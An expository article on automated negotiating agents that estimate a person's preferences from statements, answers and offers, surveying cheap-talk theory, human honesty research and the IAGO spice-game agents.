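# Negotiating agents that learn a person's preferences from what the person discloses and answers

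## Bargaining over several issues, and what a preference model is

A negotiating agent is a computer program that exchanges offers with another party until the two agree or run out of time. Interest in such programs goes back to the early 1980s, and since about 1997 researchers have been giving them ways to estimate what the other side wants. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys these methods for the case where both parties are programs. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute. Two people may exchange only about ten offers, and they make up for it by talking about what they want.

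When an agent's counterpart (the party on the other side of the negotiation) is a person, the agent can therefore learn from conversation. It can ask what the person wants, and it can disclose some of its own preferences to encourage the person to do the same. It then has to turn a remark like "I like spices best" into an estimate of the person's preferences that is good enough to bargain with. Much of what the person says responds to what the agent has asked, offered or disclosed, so the agent's own behavior helps produce the evidence it learns from.

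### A game with four issues

In multi-issue bargaining, the parties negotiate over several items or terms at once, and each of these "issues" is worth a different amount to each side. A job offer is a familiar case, with salary, bonus, stock options and vacation days all open together. Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, tested four agents against people on a simpler game whose arithmetic fits on a napkin. The two players have ten minutes to divide five units each of spices, bananas, gold and iron, which earn them these points:

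| Issue (five units each) | Points per unit, person | Points per unit, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spices | 4 | 1 |
| Bananas | 3 | 2 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 |
| Iron | 1 | 4 |

Each number in the table is an issue weight, the worth of one unit of an issue to one party. A party's score is the sum of weight times quantity over all the issues:

$$U = \sum_i w_i \, q_i$$

Theorists call this additive utility, because each issue contributes its own amount whatever happens on the others.

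If the players split every item evenly, each gets two and a half units of each. The person scores 2.5 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25 points and the agent also scores 25, so the joint value, the sum of what the deal is worth to both sides, is 50. (With whole units, the person can take three spices, two bananas, two gold and three iron for the same scores.) If each side instead takes the items it values most, the person gets all the spices and bananas, for 20 + 15 = 35 points, and the agent gets all the gold and iron, also for 35. Joint value rises to 70, the most the game allows. The extra 20 points come from moving goods to whoever values them more. For each unit of spices that passes from the agent to the person, the agent loses 1 point and the person gains 4.

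If time runs out without a deal, each player gets a fallback of 4 points. Negotiation textbooks call the fallback a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Mell and Gratch told each player their own fallback but not the other's.

An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The even split fails this test, since trading by priority gives both sides ten points more. Efficiency is not the same thing as fairness, though. A deal in which the person takes all twenty units, 50 points to nothing, is Pareto-efficient too, because the agent could gain only at the person's expense. (The agent would refuse it and take its 4 points.)

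All of this depends on the two columns of the table differing. If both players had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, their combined score would be 50 under every division, so one side's gain would always be the other's loss.

### From answers to a model

The agent knows its own column of the table but not the person's. A preference model is the agent's current estimate of the person's column, or at least of how the numbers in it rank, which gives the person's priorities in order.

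Ties aside, four issues allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 priority orders. If the person says that spices are best, 18 of the 24 contradict the statement and the agent can strike them out, leaving six. If the person adds that gold is better than iron, three are left:

- spices, bananas, gold, iron
- spices, gold, bananas, iron
- spices, gold, iron, bananas

The agent's next question affects how many orders it can rule out. The person's true order is the one at the top of the list, so asking them to compare bananas and gold would leave only that order, while asking about bananas and iron would leave two. Asking whether they prefer spices to iron would rule out none.

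The agents in the Mell and Gratch experiment kept their models in this way. The method is easy to follow, but it treats every statement as certainly true. Bayes' rule does the same job with degrees of belief:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is one candidate order, *e* is the new evidence, and the sum runs over all the candidates. An order gains probability to the extent that the evidence was more likely under it than under the other candidates. Striking out a contradicted order is the special case in which that order has zero probability of producing the statement.

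The hard part is choosing *P*(*e* | *h*), the chance that a person with a given set of priorities would say a given thing. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, assume that people speak up for an issue in proportion to its share of their total weight. Suppose the four issues have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in order of priority, and all 24 possible orders start out equally likely. A remark in favour of spices then raises the probability that spices come first from 25 to 40 per cent. The striking-out method, given the stronger statement that spices are best, raises it to 100 per cent. The proportional rule still assumes that the speaker is broadly sincere, and Konishi and colleagues suggest that later versions could discount statements that fit badly with the same party's offers.

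To propose a useful trade, an agent needs to find one issue that it values more than its counterpart does and another that the counterpart values more. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) follow earlier work in arguing that the order of the weights is typically enough for this. Their program treats every possible ranking as a hypothesis and fills in the weights by formula, at equal steps. For four issues, the formula gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which happen to match the weights of the person in the spice game. It would misjudge anyone whose priorities are less evenly spaced.

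The spacing between weights can determine whether a trade is worth making. A person with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gains by giving up one unit of spices for two of bananas, losing 4 points and getting 6. A person with weights of 8, 3, 2 and 1 has the same priority order but would lose 8 points and get 6 from the same trade.

A ranking also leaves out the person's fallback. Someone with an outside offer worth 40 points would turn down the 35-point deal, and an agent could not explain the refusal from even a perfect ranking. The method of Konishi and colleagues does not estimate fallbacks either.

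Links between issues are also missing, because the additive formula itself cannot represent them. For example, a unit of spices has no fixed value to a cook who can use the spices only together with the bananas. As Baarslag and colleagues explain, richer formulas can add a term for each pair of issues, but with four issues that means learning six quantities on top of the original four. A negotiation with a person seldom yields enough evidence for that.

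### Statements, answers and offers

The agent gets evidence about a person's preferences from what the person volunteers, their answers to direct questions such as "Do you like bars of iron best?", and their offers. Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, call what people state outright explicit information and what the agent can infer from their offers implicit information. For example, someone who keeps all the apples and offers the bananas probably cares less about bananas.

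Offers are somewhat credible because a party that makes one may be held to it. For this reason, researchers studying programs that bargain with each other have mostly relied on offers and dismissed statements as "cheap talk". But an agent can learn little from an offer without assuming something about how the person bargains. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the counterpart opens with its ideal deal and then lowers its demand slowly, by about 5 per cent of its maximum each round. Suppose that two rounds after the opening, when the agent expects a demand worth 90 per cent of the maximum, the person asks for everything except the iron. This demand is worth 45 of a possible 50 points, or 90 per cent, if iron is last in the person's order, but only 30 points, or 60 per cent, if iron is first. The agent therefore shifts its belief towards the six orders that put iron last.

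People do not bargain so regularly. Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, point out that human negotiators don't reliably maximise their expected gains, and that a dislike of unequal outcomes and a wish to return favours also influence their choices. Someone who proposes splitting the iron in half because it seems fair reveals almost nothing about how much they value iron. An offer may also be a compromise between what the person wants and what they think the agent wants, so an agent that treats it as a plain statement of preference will misread it.

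Estimating the other parties' preferences from their statements as well as their offers helps somewhat. Konishi and colleagues simulated a dispute over a sports facility among six parties, all played by a language model, in which only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. All six agreed in 62 per cent of 500 runs when every party modelled the others from both statements and offers, compared with 56 per cent when they used offers alone and 37 per cent when they kept no explicit model. Adding statements also reduced the average error of the estimates, although the estimates for the mayor were more accurate from offers alone. When only the leading party kept a model, adding statements made almost no difference to the agreement rate (46 against 45 per cent).

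A more accurate model does not guarantee a better deal. In a salary negotiation study with 232 people, Johnson and Gratch found that an agent that learned from people's offers as well as their statements understood their preferences better, but joint value did not rise overall. It did rise, from about 102 to 106 points, when the agent's own offers showed its priorities by conceding most on what it valued least. Yet the people who received these offers ended up with a worse idea of what the agent wanted, which suggests they could accept a good trade without understanding why it was good.

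### The disclosure dilemma

Most people enter a negotiation with a mistaken preference model of the other party. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators expect the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, a mistake called fixed-pie bias. In the spice game, a person with this bias assumes that the agent also wants spices most and iron least. Every division then seems to add up to 50, so the even split looks as good as any other.

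Talking can reduce the bias. Thompson and Hastie found that most of the learning happened in the first few minutes, and that negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they found the same mistaken starting point in people's numerical estimates, ratings and the thoughts they spoke aloud as they worked. Even after talking, a substantial number of the negotiators in the 1990 studies never noticed when they and the other side wanted the same thing.

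Information that lets an agent propose a better trade also lets it exploit the person. Suppose the agent learns that the person wants spices above all. It can propose the 70-point deal, or it can withhold the spices until the person gives up everything else, which leaves the person with 20 points and the agent with 45. Joint value is then 65, well above that of the even split, and the deal is Pareto-efficient, but the person would have done better with the 25 points from an uninformed split. Revealing one's fallback is even riskier, because an agent that knows the person will otherwise get 4 points can offer two units of spices, worth 8, and keep the rest. People do often reject offers that lopsided, although one experiment that Lin and Kraus describe found them more willing to reject unfair offers from other people than from a computer.

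*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) gave the problem its usual name in the research literature, the "information dilemma". Mell and Gratch use an older name, the "dilemma of honesty", which they take from the psychologist Harold Kelley.

Experiments disagree about how risky it is to reveal one's preferences. In two experiments by Murnighan and colleagues, negotiators who revealed their preferences did worse, and experienced negotiators beat novices by a wide margin, especially when the parties were mostly competing for the same things and the stakes were high. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) describes a similar risk: an opening offer can backfire if it reveals that the sender wants the same outcome as the recipient on some issue. But Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, found that joint outcomes improved even when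 only one side gave information, and that those who gave it earned no less than their opponents. The effect of disclosure probably depends on how much room there is for trades. Reviewing earlier work in *Honesty pays*, van Beest, Steinel and Murnighan (2011) note that truth-tellers in two-party bargaining often do worse than liars, but that disclosure can raise the discloser's own payoff when the parties want different things. A negotiator usually can't tell whether the parties want different things until somebody has disclosed something.

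One way to limit the risk is reciprocal disclosure, in which a party reveals something about its preferences in return for comparable information. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, studied how communication lets buyers and sellers do better than game theory predicts when neither knows what the item is worth to the other. In the spice game, suppose the person says that spices are best and the agent answers that iron is best. Each side still can't tell which of six possible orders the other has, but both can now see one good trade. If the person takes all the spices, the agent takes all the iron, and they halve the rest, each scores 32.5 points, for a joint value of 65 out of a possible 70. One side still has to disclose first, and the exchange doesn't protect either side against a false answer.

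## What people disclose, and how truthfully they answer direct questions

When an agent asks a person whether they prefer spices to gold, it usually can't check the answer. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. An agent can learn from them only if people have some reason to tell the truth. Honesty sometimes serves a person's own interests. People are also sometimes honest against their interests, and how often they are depends heavily on whether someone asks them and how the question is worded.

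### What talk can convey in theory

The standard model of cheap talk comes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a listener, who then chooses an action. The listener wants the action to match the number, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. In a negotiation, the number could be a person's need for spices, and the listener could be an agent that hands over spices according to the need it infers. The bias is 0.1 if the person always wants 0.1 more than the agent would give if it knew the truth.

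Exact honesty can't last here. If the agent believed every number, a person with a need of 0.5 would claim 0.6. An agent that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the person would then have to claim still more. But honesty can last if the answers are vaguer. Suppose the person says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3, and that all levels of need are equally likely. The agent responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A person whose need is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so people on either side of the line do better by answering truthfully.

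The number of distinct messages *N* that can survive in this way depends on the bias:

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, and a bias of 0.02 allows at most five. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one message is left, so talk conveys nothing. At any level of bias, there is also an outcome in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. *Trust me* (2022) describes a similar uncertainty about sellers who compete for a buyer. Competition might leave their claims at least as informative as before, or it might push the sellers of poor goods to lie more, and only experiments can settle which.

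A priority order is also a coarse message. In the spice game, a person who claims to want everything badly tells the agent nothing useful. Ranking spices above iron is informative, but it gives something up, because the agent will then expect to keep the iron. Reversing the order would be risky, since the person might end up with iron, worth 1 point a unit, instead of spices, worth 4. So when the two sides' priorities differ, people often do better by ranking honestly. An exception is the fixed-pie lie, in which a negotiator pretends to share the other side's priorities so that an unequal deal looks fair.

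Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that cheap talk can matter even when the parties bargain only over price. A buyer who admits to being keen can expect a worse price, but the admission also keeps the seller negotiating. Only buyers who stand to gain a lot from a deal will accept that tradeoff, so the seller learns something from the admission.

Disclosure works differently when people can prove what they say, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981. For example, four sellers might have used music players worth $100, $75, $50 and $25, and each can prove what theirs is worth. If all four stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $62.50, so the owners of the two best players do better by proving their value. Buyers then expect a silent seller to have one of the other two, worth $37.50 on average, so the owner of the $50 player also does better by proving its value.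 That leaves only the owner of the $25 player silent, and buyers can infer what it is worth. Economists call this unravelling.

People can prove some of what an agent would like to know. A job applicant, for example, can prove they have a fallback by showing a rival employer's written offer. But nobody has a document proving that they prefer spices to gold, so answers to questions about priorities are nearly always cheap talk.

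### Silence and direct questions

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the facts and treating silence as bad news. Buyers in experiments are often less suspicious. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies, one with 80 people and one with 74 pairs, that used a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask a direct question never heard about the fault, according to a summary in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017).

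Schweitzer and Croson found that direct questions greatly reduced deception. The questions were particularly effective against lies of omission, in which a person leaves out something relevant, but may have increased lies of commission, which are outright false statements. Many sellers tell the truth when a direct question prevents them from just keeping quiet, but some lie.

A lie does more damage than silence to an agent that strikes out every priority order the person's statements contradict. If a person in the spice game says nothing, the true order stays on the agent's list. If the person falsely says that iron is best, the agent strikes out the true order and keeps only wrong ones. An agent that works with probabilities can later recover from the lie if it never gave the true order a probability of zero.

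The seller of a faulty computer has a strong reason to hide the fault, but both sides can gain when negotiators disclose their priorities. In Thompson's experiments, negotiators either told the other side about their own interests or asked about the other side's. Thompson first studied pairs in which both members exchanged information, and then pairs in which only one did. Joint outcomes rose significantly even when only one member asked, so an agent does not need to wait for the person to begin. Negotiators who judged the other side's interests more accurately also reached better results.

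Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990), in *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes*, similarly found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient, and that differences in how much each side shared did not affect how they split the proceeds. This is more encouraging than Murnighan and colleagues' finding that disclosure led to losses.

People don't always volunteer information that would help them. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) reports that pairs with cooperative motives reached agreement by discussing their priorities, whereas pairs in which each negotiator cared mainly about their own result shared little. An agent will probably have to ask a self-interested person about their priorities.

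### How the wording changes the answer

Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three ways of asking about something a person would rather hide. In the experiment closest to ordinary bargaining, 219 people played the seller of a used iPod and earned a bonus of 5 per cent of the selling price. The iPod looked good but had twice frozen and lost all its music. A scripted buyer then asked one of three questions in an online chat:

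- "What can you tell me about it?"
- "It doesn't have any problems, does it?"
- "What problems does it have?"

Only 8 per cent of sellers mentioned the crashes when the buyer asked the general question, compared with 61 per cent when the buyer assumed that there were no problems and 89 per cent when the buyer assumed that there were some. Of the sellers who heard the general question, 93 per cent named at least one of the iPod's good points.

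The other two experiments in the table followed the same plan. In one, people imagined interviewing for an internship and answered a question about taking false sick days, gossiping or using work time for personal email. In the other, participants acted as hiring managers and met face to face with a job candidate played by the researchers' assistant. The managers earned an extra dollar if the candidate took the job, and they knew that junior staff had kept complaining of abuse since suing the firm.

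| What people admitted | General question | Question assuming no problem | Question assuming a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor misconduct at work (900 people) | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Continuing staff complaints (101 people) | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| An iPod's crashes (219 people) | 8% | 61% | 89% |

An agent could use these percentages in Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all used iPods have such a fault, and the owners of sound ones never invent it. If the seller mentions no fault, the chance that the iPod is faulty drops from 50 per cent to 48 per cent after the general question, to 28 per cent after the question that assumes no problem, and to 10 per cent after the question that assumes a problem. The seller's reply may be identical in all three cases, so an agent that records the answer but not how it asked will misjudge how strong the evidence is.

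What people infer about the questioner partly explains the difference in honesty. Sellers rated the buyer who asked "What problems does it have?" as better informed (3.7 against 2.3 on a five-point scale) and more assertive than the buyer who asked the general question, "What can you tell me about it?" Minson and colleagues estimate that perceived knowledge accounts for a little under half of the difference in honesty between the general question and the two specific ones. Perceived assertiveness accounts for about an eighth of the difference between the question that assumes a problem and the other two. The rest may arise simply because a seller can answer the general question truthfully and at length without mentioning the crashes, which is hardly possible when asked what problems there are.

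Assertive questions did not make the hiring managers think less of the candidate. But in another experiment, people judged a questioner more harshly for asking assertively about uncommon behavior.

An agent shouldn't always build an assumption into its questions. The faults in these experiments were facts, and everyone involved would agree that they were bad, but priorities are less clear-cut. "How much more do you care about salary than vacation?" assumes an order, much as "What problems does it have?" assumes a problem, and a person who cares more about vacation, or who hasn't thought about it, may go along with the assumption. Minson and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus on this danger. People watched a film of a car and then heard a question that mentioned it passing a barn. There was no barn, yet a week later they were more likely to remember one than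 people whose question hadn't mentioned it.

The misconduct experiment has this weakness because the researchers could not know who had really taken false sick days, and some of the extra admissions may have come from people simply agreeing with the question. The hiring and iPod experiments avoid it because the researchers had written the facts themselves. In their review *Questions and deception*, VanEpps and Hart (2022) note that a question signals both what answer the questioner expects and what the questioner knows. When the questioner has no idea what the answer is, as with a person's priorities, asking for a comparison in neutral terms is probably safer.

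### True statements that mislead

A person can also answer a direct question with true statements that mislead the questioner, which Rogers and colleagues call paltering. For example, if asked whether a car has ever had problems, its owner might say that it drives very smoothly and started easily in the freezing cold last week, but not mention that a mechanic twice had to get it started.

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is common among people who negotiate for a living. Of 184 managers on a course in advanced negotiation, 52 per cent told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they lied outright that often. About a third considered their paltering honest, while 5 per cent considered their lies honest.

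Paltering also works nearly as well as lying. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial use. They asked the buyer, who was working for the researchers, whether the plan was commercial, which it always was. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, misleading the seller with true statements, such as that they had only ever developed residential property before. On average, sellers would accept $53.6 million after hearing the truth, $45.2 million after a lie and $46.5 million after a palter. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Only 8 per cent of the sellers in the paltering group realised that the buyer had commercial plans. The group trusted the buyer as much as the sellers who had heard the truth did, but their trust fell sharply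 when they learned the facts.

When both sides were ordinary participants, the advantage was less clear. In 98 pairs, buyers told to palter (mislead with true statements) made about $1.6 million more on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest. But they failed to reach a deal in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the honest group, and the two groups' average profits were nearly the same when failed negotiations were included.

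Telling buyers to be honest had a limited effect. Of the 51 buyers told to answer directly and without lying, ten paltered, meaning they used true statements to mislead, and four lied. Rogers and colleagues describe 49 per cent of these buyers as dishonest, which is too harsh because the figure includes eight buyers whose sellers never asked about their plans.

How badly a palter (a true statement meant to mislead) misleads an agent depends on how the agent interprets it. "We have only ever developed residential property before" does not contradict a commercial plan, so a program that rules out only what a statement contradicts would correctly stay uncertain. Human listeners infer, as the speaker intends, that the new plan is residential too. A program designed to understand conversation as people do may be fooled in the same way. It could protect itself by checking whether the reply answers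 the question and asking again if it doesn't.

People can also avoid answering a direct question by deflecting, or responding with a question of their own. T. Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer studied this response to awkward questions in eight experiments published in 2020. Observers found people who deflected more trustworthy and likeable than people who openly declined to answer. An agent faced with deflection risks answering the person's question and revealing something about itself, while failing to register that its own question went unanswered.

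### Where people are more honest than theory predicts

People in real markets are more honest than the simplest economic models assume, in which everyone lies whenever they would benefit. *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* quotes the economist Uri Gneezy's observation that private owners sell good used cars without a warranty, which would be hard if buyers could trust nothing a seller said. It adds that in many experiments most people pass up the chance to deceive.

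An experiment by Rogers and colleagues roughly measures this reluctance. They asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start, and offered a one-dollar bonus if the sale went through. A buyer emailed to ask whether the car had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of a sale. Half of the participants could instead lie, which gave an 80 per cent chance, and the other half could palter (mislead the buyer with true statements), which gave a 60 per cent chance.

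| Alternative to the truth | Average gain over telling the truth | Share who told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 50 cents | 45% |
| Palter | 30 cents | 29% |

Many people seem to have cared about not saying anything false. If they had cared only about money, everyone would have chosen to mislead, and if they had cared about whether the buyer ended up with a true belief, the larger reward for lying should have tempted more of them than the smaller reward for paltering (misleading with true statements). They also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie. The sums were tiny and the buyer imaginary, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a house sale, but the preference fits the managers' accounts of their own habits.

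People are more honest than the simple models predict when they must make a plain statement that they know to be true or false. When they can stay silent or choose among true statements, they act much more in line with self-interest. Silence is more common than the theory of provable facts predicts, because listeners often fail to hold it against the person who stays silent.

People are also less honest when nobody will find out. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) found more deception when negotiators' private information was never revealed. Political scientists have used the opposite effect in surveys. According to Minson and colleagues, people admitted more often that they hadn't voted when they thought researchers would check their answers. An agent can seldom threaten to check what a person says about their priorities, since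 there is no public record of them, but it can compare what the person says with the offers they make.

### Answering a machine

People might be franker with a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. In a 2014 study led by Gale Lucas, people talked to a virtual interviewer in a health setting. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly than those who believed a human was controlling it. However, Elizabeth Merwin and colleagues reported in 2025 that people gave personal information to an AI and to a human about equally.

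Negotiation gives people another reason to hold back, because the other side can use what they say against them. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025), 82 people bargained with the same kind of scripted opponent on IAGO, an online platform for negotiation between people and software agents. Some participants believed the opponent was a person and others believed it was an AI. This belief made no detectable difference to how often they lied or how many points they scored, although those who thought they were dealing with a person felt somewhat more engaged. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in lying.

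The participants also chose whether to let the opponent see their facial expressions through a webcam, although the system did not actually transmit them. Of the 28 who declined, 11 lied during the negotiation, compared with 9 of the 54 who agreed. Those who declined also scored higher, averaging 25.5 points against 20.9, and lying explained part of the gap.

Jahan and Mell suggest that being hidden makes deception easier, but participants chose whether to turn their cameras on, and anyone who already planned to lie had a good reason to keep theirs off. Testing whether the camera itself makes people more honest would require assigning it at random. Only 20 of the 82 participants lied at all, even though lying was associated with higher scores and carried no penalty.

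### Tough agents and the willingness to deceive

How an agent bargains may affect people's honesty more than whether they think it is a machine. In 2018, Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World*, asked people to imagine that they had bought a software agent to negotiate for them. The participants rated 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise it) to 7 (certainly would). They then bargained against one of four agents for ten minutes and rated the tactics again.

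Two tough agents opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly when the person objected. The other two made fair offers throughout and took the person's stated preferences into account. In each pair, one agent was friendly and the other was rude. None of them lied, and all answered questions about their own preferences truthfully.

Tough agents earned more than fair ones in the short run, averaging 36.6 points against 32.1, while their human opponents averaged 24.7 and 30.1 respectively. But people who had faced a tough agent became more willing to let their own agent misrepresent their goals, with the average rating rising from 3.63 to 4.09. Among those who had faced a fair agent, it fell slightly, from 3.96 to 3.84. Rudeness had no reliable effect.

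Part of this change could be regression to the mean, because the two groups already differed before they met any agent, and the group that started lower is the one that rose. But regression to the mean alone would not have raised that group above the other.

*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment again alongside two surveys, this time with a combined score for misrepresenting, withholding information and feigning negative emotions. The score's fall after a fair agent, from 4.30 to 3.99, is too large to put down to chance, but its rise after a tough agent, from 4.10 to 4.32, could be due to chance. The combined score is therefore stronger evidence that fair treatment makes people less willing to deceive than that tough treatment makes them more willing.

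In a survey of 741 people, those with more negotiating experience approved of deception slightly more. In a smaller survey of 173, the link with experience was stronger, and people who described their past negotiations as unpleasant approved of deception more than others with the same amount of experience. Participants in all three studies were much more willing to accept withholding information, which they rated at about 5, than misrepresentation, which they rated below 4. People in the larger survey were also more willing to approve deceptive tactics for an agent acting on their behalf than for themselves, although earlier research had suggested that delegating to an agent makes people fairer.

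All of these ratings measure what people would let their own software do in a later negotiation, not whether they lie when the tough agent they are facing asks about their priorities. People might well lie to it, and research on negotiators' expectations suggests one way this could happen.

Mason, Wiley and Ames, in *From belief to deceit*, found that people overestimate how many others approve of deception. In a sample of 125 American adults, only 7 per cent thought of negotiation mainly as a game in which tricks are natural. Yet even those who saw it as a matter of principle guessed that 25 per cent of other people would see it as a game. When Mason and colleagues changed what negotiators believed about other people's ethics, those led to believe others were less ethical deceived more, including in a live negotiation for money. An agent that opens by demanding nearly everything could encourage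 that belief, and so get less truthful answers to its next questions.

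## Four agents that ask and tell: the IAGO experiments

The designer of a negotiating agent decides what the agent asks, what it tells people about itself and what it assumes when they say nothing, but can't make people honest. In the spice game experiment, Mell and Gratch tested what happens when an agent tells people less. Two of their four agents answered questions about their own preferences, and the other two refused. People sent more messages about preferences to the agents that refused, but those negotiations produced less joint value and more often ended without a deal.

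### The platform and its menu

All four agents run on the Interactive Arbitration Guide Online, or IAGO, a website where people negotiate with software. Mell and Gratch presented it in *IAGO* in 2016 as an alternative to platforms on which two programs trade complete offers as fast as they can. People usually settle a few items at a time, and they show pleasure or annoyance and go back on things they have agreed to. IAGO therefore lets either side act at any moment, propose a division of only some of the items, or send an emoticon. Nothing is binding until both sides formally accept a division of everything. Someone who has agreed to give up an item can ask for it back a minute later without penalty, so a partial offer is little more credible than talk.

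People talk to the agent by picking messages from a menu. Ten types of message concern preferences. They express five relations, each as a statement or a question:

| Relation | Statement | Question | Orders left, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than | I like gold more than iron | Do you like gold more than iron? | 12 |
| Less than | I like iron less than gold | Do you like iron less than gold? | 12 |
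| Best | I like spices best | Do you like spices best? | 6 |
| Least | I like iron least | Do you like iron least? | 6 |
| Equally | I like gold and iron equally | Do you like gold and iron equally? | 0 |

The last column gives the number of priority orders in the spice game that fit the statement, if the agent knows nothing else. Three statements can settle the whole order. For example, "spices best" leaves six orders, "iron least" cuts those to two, and "bananas more than gold" leaves one. No order fits "equally", because the agents consider only orders without ties. Mell and Gratch don't explain what the agents do with such a statement, although nobody in the spice game could truthfully make one.

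Every message on the menu has an exact meaning, so the agent doesn't have to interpret language. But the menu also keeps people from being vague, which Mell and Gratch point out they often are when they want to avoid giving away anything critical about their preferences. On IAGO, a person who might otherwise say "I could probably live without the iron" has to rank the iron or keep quiet. The ten messages also can't express how much more the person likes one item than another. And a list of ready-made comparisons reminds people that they can compare items, which they might not think to do with an empty text box. Counts of these messages are useful for comparing IAGO agents with each other, but they are a poor guide to how much people would disclose in free conversation.

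### Checking statements against each other

All four agents keep their preference models by striking out the priority orders that contradict what the person has said. They never lie, and they assume that the person doesn't either. If a new statement leaves no order standing, the agent works through these steps:

1. Set aside the oldest statement and see whether any order fits the rest. If none does, try the next oldest instead, and so on.
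2. As soon as this works, drop the statement that caused the trouble and tell the person which one it was.
3. If only removing the newest statement would work, discard all the statements and tell the person.

Suppose a person says they like spices best, then that they like gold more than iron, and then that they like bananas more than spices. The first two statements leave three possible orders, and the third eliminates them all. Without the first statement, six orders fit the other two, so the agent drops it and tells the person. The procedure favours recent statements, which makes sense if people mostly contradict themselves because they clicked on the wrong item earlier or have changed their minds.

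It can also throw away good information. Suppose the person truthfully says that spices are best and iron is worst, and then clicks by mistake on "I like iron more than spices". Both older statements contradict the new one, so removing one of them doesn't resolve the conflict. The agent discards all three and goes back to 24 possible orders, although the first two statements agreed with each other.

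This check detects only contradictions, so a person who lies consistently will pass it. The agents could catch some of these lies by comparing the person's statements with their offers, but they compare statements only with other statements. A later agent, *ASTRA* (2025), also asks about preferences early, but then checks its estimate against the person's behavior.

### Guessing in the agent's own favour

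Several orders usually remain possible, but the agent needs one to work out an offer. It picks the order that would benefit it most and assumes that order is true until the person says something that rules it out. Mell and Gratch call this rule the Minimax Preference Algorithm. The name is confusing because "minimax" normally refers to preparing for the worst case, while they describe the agents as optimistic.

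In the spice game, the agent wants iron most, followed by gold, bananas and spices. It would gain most from a person with the reverse order, because it could satisfy that person with goods it barely wants. So before the person has said anything, the agent assumes that their order is spices, bananas, gold, iron, which is also the order that Mell and Gratch gave every participant. No truthful statement can rule this order out, so if the agents followed the published rule, their models of honest people were right from the start, and nothing those people said could improve them.

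The rule does worse with other people. Suppose someone's true order is gold, iron, bananas, spices, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points a unit, and they tell the agent that gold is best. Six orders fit that statement, and the agent picks gold, spices, bananas, iron, the closest of them to the reverse of its own ranking. It then estimates that spices are worth 3 points to the person and iron 1, when the opposite is true. Giving the person two units of spices and keeping one unit of iron looks generous by this estimate, with 6 points for the person and 4 for the agent, but the person really gets only 2. They could correct the agent by saying that they like iron more than spices, but they would have to realise that it had assumed the opposite.

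An agent could instead average over the orders that remain possible. If the person says that spices are best and that gold is better than iron, three orders remain, and averaging them values bananas at 2 points, gold at about 2.7 and iron at about 1.3. The IAGO rule values bananas at 3, gold at 2 and iron at 1. Those values are correct for participants in the spice game, but they would overrate bananas by 2 points for someone who cared about them least.

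Accounts differ on how Pinocchio, one of the four agents, guesses a person's preferences. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019), an article on a later competition, says that Pinocchio takes a "highly optimistic view" of the remaining preference orders. But Johnson and Gratch write that the agent has a fixed-pie bias by default, so it assumes that the person shares its own ranking until they say otherwise. The software may have changed by 2020. In the spice game, the optimistic guess gets all six pairs of items in the right order, while the fixed-pie guess gets all six wrong. The agent also bases its offers on its guess, so a wrong guess can go unnoticed for a while.

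### Free and strategic agents

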